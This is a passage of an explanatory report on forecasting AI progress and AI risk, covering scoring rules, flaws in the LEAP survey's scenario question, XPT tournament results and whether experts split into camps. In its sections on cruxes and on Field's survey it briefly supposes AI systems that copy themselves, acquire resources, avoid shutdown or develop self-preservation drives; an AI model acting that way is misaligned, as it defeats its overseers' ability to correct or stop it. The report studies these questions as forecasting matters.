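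The analysis may understate how much the scenarios matter, because it excludes people whose answers don't fit together. If someone gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens but 4% overall, their overall forecast must have a standard deviation of at least 3.3 points. Karger and colleagues exclude anyone whose overall range is too narrow in this way, because their answers imply a negative variance for the other scenarios. The larger the gap people see between rapid progress and the other scenarios, the wider their overall range must be to pass this check, so it may remove some of the people who think the future depends most on how fast AI improves.

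## How middle scenarios are resolved and scored

Organizers who reward accurate forecasts have to decide which outcome happened and how many points each forecast earns. Both decisions are harder when the scale includes middle outcomes. For example, people looking back from 2030 may disagree about whether AI progress was moderate or rapid. Forecasters who know the scoring method may also adjust their answers to suit it.

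### Three scores for the same forecast

Suppose the possible outcomes are slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. One forecaster gives them 45%, 10% and 45%, which is a two-peaked forecast. Another gives 10%, 45% and 45%. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be a forecaster's probabilities, and let o be 1 for the outcome that happens and 0 for the others. On all three of these scores, lower is better:

Brier score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + (p₃ − o₃)²

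logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

ranked probability score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₁ + p₂ − o₁ − o₂)²

The ranked score uses running totals, so the order of the outcomes matters. (The last running total is always 100%, so it drops out.)

If progress turns out to be rapid, the two forecasters tie on the Brier score at 0.515, because their scores are sums of the same three squares. They also tie on the logarithmic score, at 0.80, since both gave rapid progress 45%. On the ranked score, where lower is better, the two-peaked forecaster gets 0.505 and the other gets 0.3125. The second forecaster does better because the ranked score takes into account how close the other categories are to the outcome, and this forecaster put most of the remaining probability on moderate progress, the category next to rapid.

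| What happens | Brier, 45/10/45 | Brier, 10/45/45 | Ranked, 45/10/45 | Ranked, 10/45/45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.515 | 1.215 | 0.505 | 1.0125 |
| Moderate progress | 1.215 | 0.515 | 0.405 | 0.2125 |
| Rapid progress | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.505 | 0.3125 |

As the middle row shows, a two-peaked forecaster gets their best ranked score when moderate progress happens, although they gave it only a 10% chance. This is because neither of their running totals is far off. The same outcome gives them their worst Brier score. An organizer who publishes only ranked scores could therefore make people who had nearly ruled out the middle look fairly good at predicting it.

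The choice of score depends on what the forecast is for. If rapid progress arrives, a government that prepared for moderate progress is better placed than one that prepared for slow progress, and the ranked score reflects this by rewarding near misses. When the outcomes have no natural order, as in a forecast of which company will lead the field, there are no near misses to reward.

### Honest answers and prizes for first place

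The reward for near misses gives a two-peaked forecaster no reason to move probability toward the middle. All three scores are proper, so people expect the best result when they report what they believe. Someone who believes 45/10/45 expects a ranked score of 0.495 from an honest answer and a worse score of 0.575 from a hedged answer of 25/50/25.

Proper rules don't push people toward 0% or 100% either. Suppose someone gives an event a probability of p but reports q. If the penalty is the squared distance from the outcome, they expect a penalty of

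p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the answer, and it is zero when q = p. A person who believes the probability is 70% receives an average penalty of 0.21 for answering honestly and 0.30 for answering 100%.

Scoring forecasts by plain distance from the outcome, instead of squared distance, isn't proper, because forecasters can lower their expected penalty by misreporting their beliefs. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is a straight line in q, so forecasters minimize it by reporting 100% if their belief is above 50% and 0% if it is below. A group whose beliefs all lie close to 50%, some above and some below, would then give answers at the two ends of the scale.

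A prize for first place can do the same damage even when points are awarded by a proper scoring rule. Suppose 20 contestants answer five independent questions, and all of them think each event has a 70% chance. If they all answer honestly, they tie, and each has a 5% chance of winning a random draw for the prize. If one contestant instead answers 100% on every question, that person comes first whenever all five events happen, which has a 17% chance (0.7⁵). Exaggerating worsens this person's expected score but more than triples their chance of winning the prize.

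The other contestants can reason the same way. Suppose a single question decides the contest and 100 people all give the event a 70% chance. If 70 of them answer 100% and 30 answer 0%, each has a 1% chance of the prize, and none can gain by switching. Anyone who honestly answered 70% would never win. A chart of the answers has a peak at each end, even though everyone agrees on the probability. The mean is still 70%, but the median is 100%. Organizers can avoid this by holding a lottery in which each contestant's chance of winning rises in proportion to their points.

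Projects that study AI forecasts pay experts for different things. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a year of surveys regardless of accuracy, according to Murphy and colleagues, and adds prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasoning. The flat fee gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. How much the accuracy prizes encourage exaggeration depends on how strongly they favor the top few forecasters. For their study of the American economy, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour and offered $500 prizes for the best written reasoning. Those forecasters had no accuracy contest that might encourage exaggeration, but also no financial reward for being right.

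Proper scoring rules may also give too little reward for precision about very small probabilities. Someone who believes a risk is one in a million but writes 1% expects to lose only 0.0001 under the squared penalty and 0.01 under the logarithmic one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock list choosing rules that encourage such fine distinctions as one of the ten main challenges for tournaments on existential risk.

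### LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose "slow progress," "moderate progress" or "rapid progress" as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, leaving about 49% for moderate.

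When Murphy and colleagues published the results in November 2025, they presented these shares as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from the same month, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability, just as a forecast that Joe Biden would get 55% of the vote in 2020 didn't mean he had a 55% chance of winning.

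A blogger then separated three questions that are easy to confuse:

- How likely is it that progress will be rapid?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panelists' most common choice?
- What share of the panelists will choose "rapid"?

LEAP asked for the share of panelists who would choose each scenario. But a footnote described the question as being about the most common choice, and the main text reported the answers as the chance of rapid progress.

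Even a perfect reasoner would answer these questions differently. In the blogger's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, they think there is a 90% chance that the panel will recognize it, and if it doesn't, a 20% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" anyway. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

More than a third of that 36% comes from cases in which the panel is wrong. If the panel errs 10% of the time in either direction, the answer is 28%.

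The same numbers can represent vote shares, with 90% of panelists choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The best answer is then the average, 36%, if the penalty is the squared distance from the actual share, or the value in the more likely scenario, 20%, if the penalty is the plain distance. The institute grades this question by squared distance, but few panelists are likely to have worked that out during the survey. One superforecaster on the panel said afterward that he had misread the question.

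Different beliefs can also produce the same share. Suppose one panelist expects a unanimous vote in 2030, gives even odds to "slow" and "rapid", and so answers 50% for each, the average of 0% and 100%. Another is certain that the panel will split evenly between the two, and also answers 50% for each. The first panelist's belief about the vote has two peaks, at 0% and 100%, with nothing in between, while the second's has a single peak at 50%.

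The format can even make a two-peaked belief produce a single-peaked forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to slow and rapid progress, and no chance to moderate progress. Because many people pick the middle option when they are unsure, the forecaster expects the panel to vote 45% slow, 45% moderate and 10% rapid if progress is slow, and 10% slow, 45% moderate and 45% rapid if it is rapid. The forecaster's average shares are then 27.5% slow, 45% moderate and 27.5% rapid, which looks a lot like the averages that LEAP published. The published figures are therefore weak evidence that experts expect a moderate outcome.

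LEAP could have distinguished these panelists by asking for a range, as it does on many other questions. The panelist who expects a unanimous vote would give 0% as the low value for "rapid" and 100% as the high value, while the one who expects an even split would give 50% for both.

Asking about the most common choice creates a different problem, because experts who nearly agree can give very different answers. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues used this wording with the same three scenarios. Suppose one expert is certain that the panel will vote 46% slow, 44% moderate and 10% rapid, and another is certain that it will vote 44% slow, 46% moderate and 10% rapid. The first must give "slow" a 100% chance of being the most common choice, and the second must give it 0%. Few people are that certain about a vote years ahead, so the effect is probably much weaker in practice. The middle half of the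 AI experts' answers for "slow" ranged from 16.5% to 60%, and some of that spread may come from different guesses about how a close vote would turn out.

### The institute's defense and its correction

Because the institute wants to measure accuracy, and people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, it did not simply ask how likely rapid progress is. A vote gives it a number to grade forecasts against. The institute also argued that the format separates a panelist's own stubbornness from the forecast. Someone who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens can still earn points by predicting what everyone else will say.

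The blogger replied that a single answer can't separate a forecaster's view of AI progress from their view of the panel. A forecaster who says 50% may think that rapid progress has an even chance and the panel will judge it well, or may think that the panel votes at random. The blogger suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario, even though those answers can't be scored, and adding a scorable question about the panel.

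By December 2, 2025, the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same correction to *Introducing LEAP*, its launch announcement. The institute maintained that the change had no large effect on the results, since this was one of 18 questions and several kinds of evidence supported each of the report's main findings. That seems fair for the report as a whole, but anyone studying how experts' beliefs about 2030 are distributed loses one of the few questions about general AI progress.

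The vote may be difficult to hold. LEAP began in June 2025 as a three-year panel, so the institute will have to bring panelists back to vote in late 2030. The number of experts who finished fell by 23% between the first and second surveys. If people who expect slow progress drop out faster than others, the vote will shift toward "rapid" for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Whether the slowest scenario was too ambitious

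The forum post began with a different complaint, that even the slow scenario describes a world with "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher in some modern homes. The post's author later guessed that the chance of such abilities by the end of 2030 was well below one in 1,000. But Murphy and colleagues had summarized the same scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels". One of them replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

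By late 2026, AI had gone beyond a central part of the slow scenario. In that scenario, AI systems rarely find new, workable solutions to difficult problems, and human-run labs make almost all scientific breakthroughs. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, and the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). In November, Anthropic's AI model Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, according to Scott's *Anthropic's Claude AI Credited With Cracking A 166-Year-Old Mathematical Prize Problem* (2026).

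Software had probably come close to the slow scenario even earlier. By May 2026, according to the research organization METR, a model from Anthropic could succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take skilled people about three hours. The scenario requires AI to do eight-hour jobs, but only about half of them, which is a looser standard for success. The complaint is strongest for robots. The post cites Metaculus forecasters, who expected a reliable, general household robot only in mid-2032, although the slow scenario requires only one that is slow and needs occasional help.

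So the slow scenario was not too ambitious about research, but the form had no option for people who expected AI to stall. They had to choose "slow", as did people who expected progress just short of moderate. The word "slow" may also have influenced answers by suggesting that this much progress was the least anyone could expect. LEAP asked only one version of the question, so the size of that effect is unknown.

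The middle option is also ambiguous when progress is uneven, because a forecast of "moderate" can mean steady progress everywhere or a mixture of the two extremes. In the rapid scenario, AI researchers compress years of work into months or days, and AI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem fits that description. But if robots still struggle with dishwashers in 2030, a panelist will have to weigh an extreme success against a disappointment and may well vote "moderate". The institute told respondents to expect such mixtures and pick the best overall match.

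### Questions that nobody can grade for decades

Some forecasts can't earn an ordinary accuracy prize. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to collect. The prize can be paid only if extinction hasn't happened, so a forecaster who cares only about the money should answer 0%. Even a proper scoring rule would then produce a cluster of forecasts at zero.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring, which grades people on how well they predict other forecasters. Organizers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. Organizers can then grade answers to a question about engineered pandemics over the next 25 years within days. The researchers pair each such question with an ordinary one that asks forecasters for their own view of the event.

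The method is meant to reward careful thought about the question. If everyone on the other team studies the evidence carefully, the best way to predict their median is to do the same. But forecasters could also score well if both teams agreed on a number in advance, or if everyone saved effort by guessing an obvious one, such as 50%. Organizers therefore need rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock advise treating the scores as imperfect proxies for accuracy, and trusting them only if they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict real events.

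Reciprocal scoring can hide two camps. Suppose six people on the other team put a risk at 1% and five put it at 40%. The median is 1%, so someone who believes 40% and knows about the split should predict 1%. If they think each camp is equally likely to have the majority, the best prediction under a squared penalty is 20.5%. A chart of such predictions could have a single peak at 20.5%, even though nobody believes the risk is 20.5%.

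This method rewards forecasters little for unusual knowledge. A forecaster with a strong new argument gains by using it only if the other team is likely to think of it too. If both teams make the same mistake, they reward each other for it. The paired questions still record the forecasters' own views, but nobody can grade those views until the event happens or the deadline passes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's question about artificial general intelligence also relies on people as judges, because it will be resolved by whether most LEAP panelists agree that the technology exists. Those panelists will have seen what AI can do, whereas the other team in reciprocal scoring knows no more about the future than the forecaster does. Forecasters give a probability directly, which avoids the confusion over shares. But the median forecast of 80% still combines the chance that the technology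 arrives with the chance that a panel would recognize it.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the first results from the XPT, covering the 38 of 172 questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

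| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' probabilities, multiplied together, make this set of results about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' do. That ratio exaggerates the experts' advantage because the four outcomes are strongly correlated. Fast progress in language models would push all of them in the same direction.

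The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, against median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. People who expect every technology to advance quickly will seem accurate about AI but not about hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extends the current trend.

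Later forecasts of AI progress have often been too low as well. In a LEAP survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hardest problems on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved three between them. The jump was therefore real but less dramatic than the percentages suggest.

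The next spring, LEAP's groups gave median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the longest tasks AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR published its result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, while the survey was still open.

But forecasters don't always underestimate AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a separate survey about 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores but too low on AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Some forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend, and others had expected companies to withhold high scores for fear of scrutiny.

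LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The survey ran from August 18 to September 15, 2025. The median expert said 60%, a quarter said more than 81%, and another quarter said less than 30%. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved about 14 months after the survey closed and 14 years before the deadline.

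An expert who said 81% gets a squared penalty of 0.04, one who said 60% gets 0.16, and one who said 30% gets 0.49. The optimists did better, but a single event is weak evidence of who has better judgment, because the expert at 81% gave it only 2.7 times the probability that the expert at 30% did.

A yes-or-no score for 2040 also ignores how early the proof came. Suppose two people each gave an 80% chance by 2040, but one put 60% on the years up to 2030 and the other only 10%. If the proof came by 2030, both get the same score on the 2040 question, but a ranked score over three periods (up to 2030, 2031 to 2040, and later or never) gives the first 0.20 and the second 0.85, where lower is better. The ranked score suits dates because they have a natural order.

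These results do not show who is right about extinction. The institute found that XPT participants who were more worried about long-run risks were about as accurate on the resolved questions as those who were less worried. The correlations between accuracy and risk forecasts were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Few of the 38 questions were about AI, so the comparison could have missed a modest link between accuracy and views on AI risk. Forecasting an AI's test scores also requires different knowledge from forecasting whether people can control it.

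The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The experts will beat the superforecasters by 2.2 points on the logarithmic score if he does, and lose by less than 0.1 if he doesn't.

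## Whether experts form two lasting camps

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the XPT participants who feared AI most and those who feared it least were about equally accurate on short-run questions. We can't yet use accuracy to decide whom to believe, but we can still ask whether these are two distinct groups, with lasting views and few people in between. The best evidence that they are comes from two projects in which the institute had people with opposing views argue for weeks or months.

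### Four months of argument

The XPT brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. Participants first forecast alone, then revised their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. They revised them again after the organizers merged the two kinds of team. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could update once more. In a podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that participants wrote more than five million words.

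Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says that forecasts for dates after 2030 earned rewards through reciprocal scoring and that good written explanations could win prizes. The table shows the final medians from about 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts. "Catastrophe" means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

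| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and with money on offer for persuading others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

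The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters on only some questions. Both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. They also roughly agreed about AI's abilities. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, in 2046, and superforecasters expected it in 2060. But they disagreed about the consequences. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

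After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI cheap and able enough to replace all human labor, arrives by 2070. The median AI expert then gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster 1%. Disagreement about when such AI arrives can't explain a gap that remains when everyone assumes the same date. (These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, didn't say that AI had to be the cause.)

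### Eight weeks with the other side

The two sides might still have agreed if they had engaged with each other more closely. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes 11 "concerned" participants, all experts, and 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating, online and in video calls.

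The forecasters estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds, from 5.8 to 5.3. The debate may have had little to do with even that change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

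The institute considers lack of engagement an unlikely explanation for the disagreement, since members of each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The typical skeptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31, which is still a lot of time for a forecast. Karger doubts that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

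Such stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. When asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". So if a debate about AI changes few minds, that is weak evidence that the camps are unusually entrenched.

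### What the two sides dispute

The groups in the 2023 project agreed that powerful AI is coming. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about four things:

- how long it will take for AI to become far more capable than people at everything that matters
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
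- whether killing every living human will remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Some skeptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many tasks would still require people. When asked what year AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median skeptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045.

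The two groups reached these answers from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the skeptics did. One reader of the institute's summary thought this might follow from their position, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when a position requires them.

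The institute also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%. Without that conclusion, their forecast should fall only to 0.09%, since 1% × 1% + 99% × 0.09% is about 0.1%. By their own figures, the skeptics had a 99% chance of reaching 2030 with almost the same view. For a typical pair of opponents, the institute expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

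Different evidence would also persuade each group, so news that reassures or alarms one may not affect the other. The concerned group's most important questions tended to be about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

### Where to draw the line

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These included extinction, a 50% fall in population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of them, and the skeptics gave 30%. The forecasts were 0.4 apart in log-odds, compared with 5.3 for existential catastrophe by 2100.

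Because the institute changed the period and the list of harms together, we can only guess how much each mattered. If the skeptics' 30% reflected a constant yearly risk, they would expect a 2.7% chance of such a harm by 2100. The longer period would then explain a factor of 11 between their two answers, and the wider range of harms a factor of about 23. But the skeptics expected AI to gain its power late, so they probably put the risk before 2100 below 2.7%, and the longer period would then explain more of the difference.

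Part of the agreement may also come from how the question was laid out. The institute listed at least five kinds of bad outcome separately, and people tend to give an outcome more total probability when it is split into several categories. That could have raised both groups' answers, and the skeptics' by more.

Forecasts of extinction can differ widely even among people who broadly agree that AI is dangerous. Suppose two people both see a 20% chance of a terrible AI disaster this century. One thinks half of such disasters would kill everyone. The other thinks only one in 100 would, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to seek them out. Their forecasts for extinction are 10% and 0.2%, so on a chart of p(doom) they would look like a pessimist and a skeptic. One reader of the 2023 study, who otherwise shared the concerned group's probabilities,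 put the chance of extinction at perhaps a fifth of the chance of extremely bad outcomes.

This explains less of the disagreement in the XPT, where most of the gap was about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity at all. If the participants had mainly disagreed about whether such a catastrophe would go on to kill everyone, their forecasts of catastrophe would have been close. But the AI experts' median was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe, compared with 7.9 times for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives the share of AI catastrophes it expected to end in extinction, which was roughly 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. The gap was smaller for catastrophe as a ratio but larger in percentage points, at 9.9 compared with 2.6 for extinction.

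The gap between superforecasters and experts disappears when the threshold is far lower. In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters and experts both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. Some respondents expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe killed more than 10% of humanity.

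LEAP's experts also gave different forecasts for different scenarios. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, close to the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% and AI experts' 12% for nearly the same event. Some people who seem to be in opposite camps may therefore be imagining different speeds of progress, although the gap in the XPT remained when participants assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070.

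People who disagree about the probability may still agree about what to do. One skeptic in the 2023 project wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The XPT's organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among risks to humanity, and both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. When asked after the tournament how they would divide $50 billion if nothing were already being spent on catastrophic risks, the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second. These allocations also depend on how neglected a problem is, so they don't directly measure probability.

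*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, distinguishes disagreements about definitions, facts, causes and morals. A single p(doom) figure combines all four.

### Who took part

We can't use the 2023 project to estimate how many people hold views in the middle, because the institute recruited its participants for their disagreement. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended the concerned experts, as did others in the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to work on the problems where they can do the most good.

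Recruiting this way can produce two groups from a profession whose forecasts have a single peak. Suppose the forecasts form a bell curve in log-odds, centered on 5% with a standard deviation of 2. An organizer who invites only people below 0.5% or above 15% excludes 61% of the profession. The participants will form two groups with nobody between them, and the members of each may hold their view sincerely and defend it for weeks.

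The XPT's two groups came from different communities, although the organizers didn't recruit people for extreme views. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and many people in that movement worry about AI. A reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that the experts who joined such an unusual project were more open to unorthodox ideas than their colleagues. Nobody knows whether those who left worried more or less about AI than those who stayed.

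A survey from February 2026 is a clearer case of selection. Before the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, the organizers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the lowest was 5%. When AI Impacts asked published AI researchers about almost the same outcome in 2023, without the deadline, the median of the 1,321 answers was 5%.

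The summit answers are good evidence of what these leaders think, but the meeting attracts people who already consider the danger serious. A chart combining these answers with those of the XPT's superforecasters would probably have two peaks, mainly because it would leave out everyone else. Even among the 59, some of the disagreement was about definitions. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

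Many people hold views between the extremes. Among famous researchers, *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%, halfway between LeCun and Yampolskiy in percent. In log-odds, the midpoint between the two groups in the 2023 project is 1.7%. The typical researcher in AI Impacts' survey, at 5%, is closer to that midpoint than to either group. The XPT's groups also overlapped. The five AI experts who best predicted other participants' answers had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, lower than the superforecasters' overall median.

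### Field's two clusters

Field looked for camps in experts' opinions rather than in their probability estimates. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field then calculated the correlations between answers and drew a network of the five most strongly correlated statements, plus how soon respondents wanted artificial general intelligence. He connected two items if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25.

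One cluster, "AI as a controllable tool", contains the views that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", contains the views that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People with "tool" views tended to know less about AI safety and to want artificial general intelligence sooner. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

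This method would produce two clusters even if there were no camps. Suppose experts differ in one trait, their general worry about AI, which follows a single bell curve. Suppose also that this worry correlates at 0.6 with agreement on each "agent" statement and at −0.6 with agreement on each "tool" statement. If nothing else links the answers, any two statements on the same side will correlate at 0.36, and any two on opposite sides at −0.36. Connecting only the pairs that correlate at 0.25 or above then produces two separate clusters of statements, even though the people form one continuous range.

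The network could have shown no clusters only if the answers had been nearly unrelated. That would mean experts had no consistent attitude to AI risk, and Field's results count against it. To test whether the experts form two groups, he would have had to sort the respondents instead of the statements and check whether two groups fit the answers better than one. He also chose the five statements because their answers correlated strongly, so the clusters look tighter than they would with all nine.

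The published averages and standard deviations rule out two extreme camps, but not two moderate ones. The three "tool" statements had averages between 2.76 and 3.13, close to the midpoint of 3, and standard deviations between 1.07 and 1.32. If half the respondents had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, the standard deviation would have been 2. But an even split between "agree" and "disagree" would give 1.0, and a single peak with 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% across the five answer options would give 1.1.

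At least 20% of respondents also held views from both clusters, since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. The largest differences were between safety researchers and everyone else. On whether we can always turn AI off, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. But safety researchers were only 9% of the sample, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship program in which Field ran the survey.

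Respondents read one of four passages, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk, and their answers barely changed. Field takes this as a sign of robust worldviews, but a few minutes of reading is a much weaker test than the eight weeks of debate in the institute's project.

### Persistence, coherence and format

The two debates show that views persist for weeks or months, but not that they last for years. XPT participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the adversarial collaboration ended in the spring of 2023. Both sides have since seen far more evidence about AI than their opponents could have given them during the debates.

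People's forecasts were fairly coherent. XPT participants who gave higher probabilities to AI disasters also tended to give higher probabilities to biological and nuclear ones, which Karger thinks may come from a general view of how fragile the world is. The skeptics' 30% over a thousand years is also consistent with their tiny figure for this century if AI gains power slowly. But the skeptics expected AI to outperform people at almost all cognitive work by 2100 and still not become the main force shaping the future until 2450. The institute lists this 350-year gap among the questions it hasn't fully answered.

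Social ties may help each group keep its views. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks participants would mostly treat such a change as a sign of new evidence, though some might just follow their friends. In the XPT, Karger and colleagues found that people with strong fears about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run. These people also gave especially extreme forecasts for distant dates, but not for near ones, where errors would soon show. Superforecasters were better at predicting other people's answers only because they were better at predicting fellow superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

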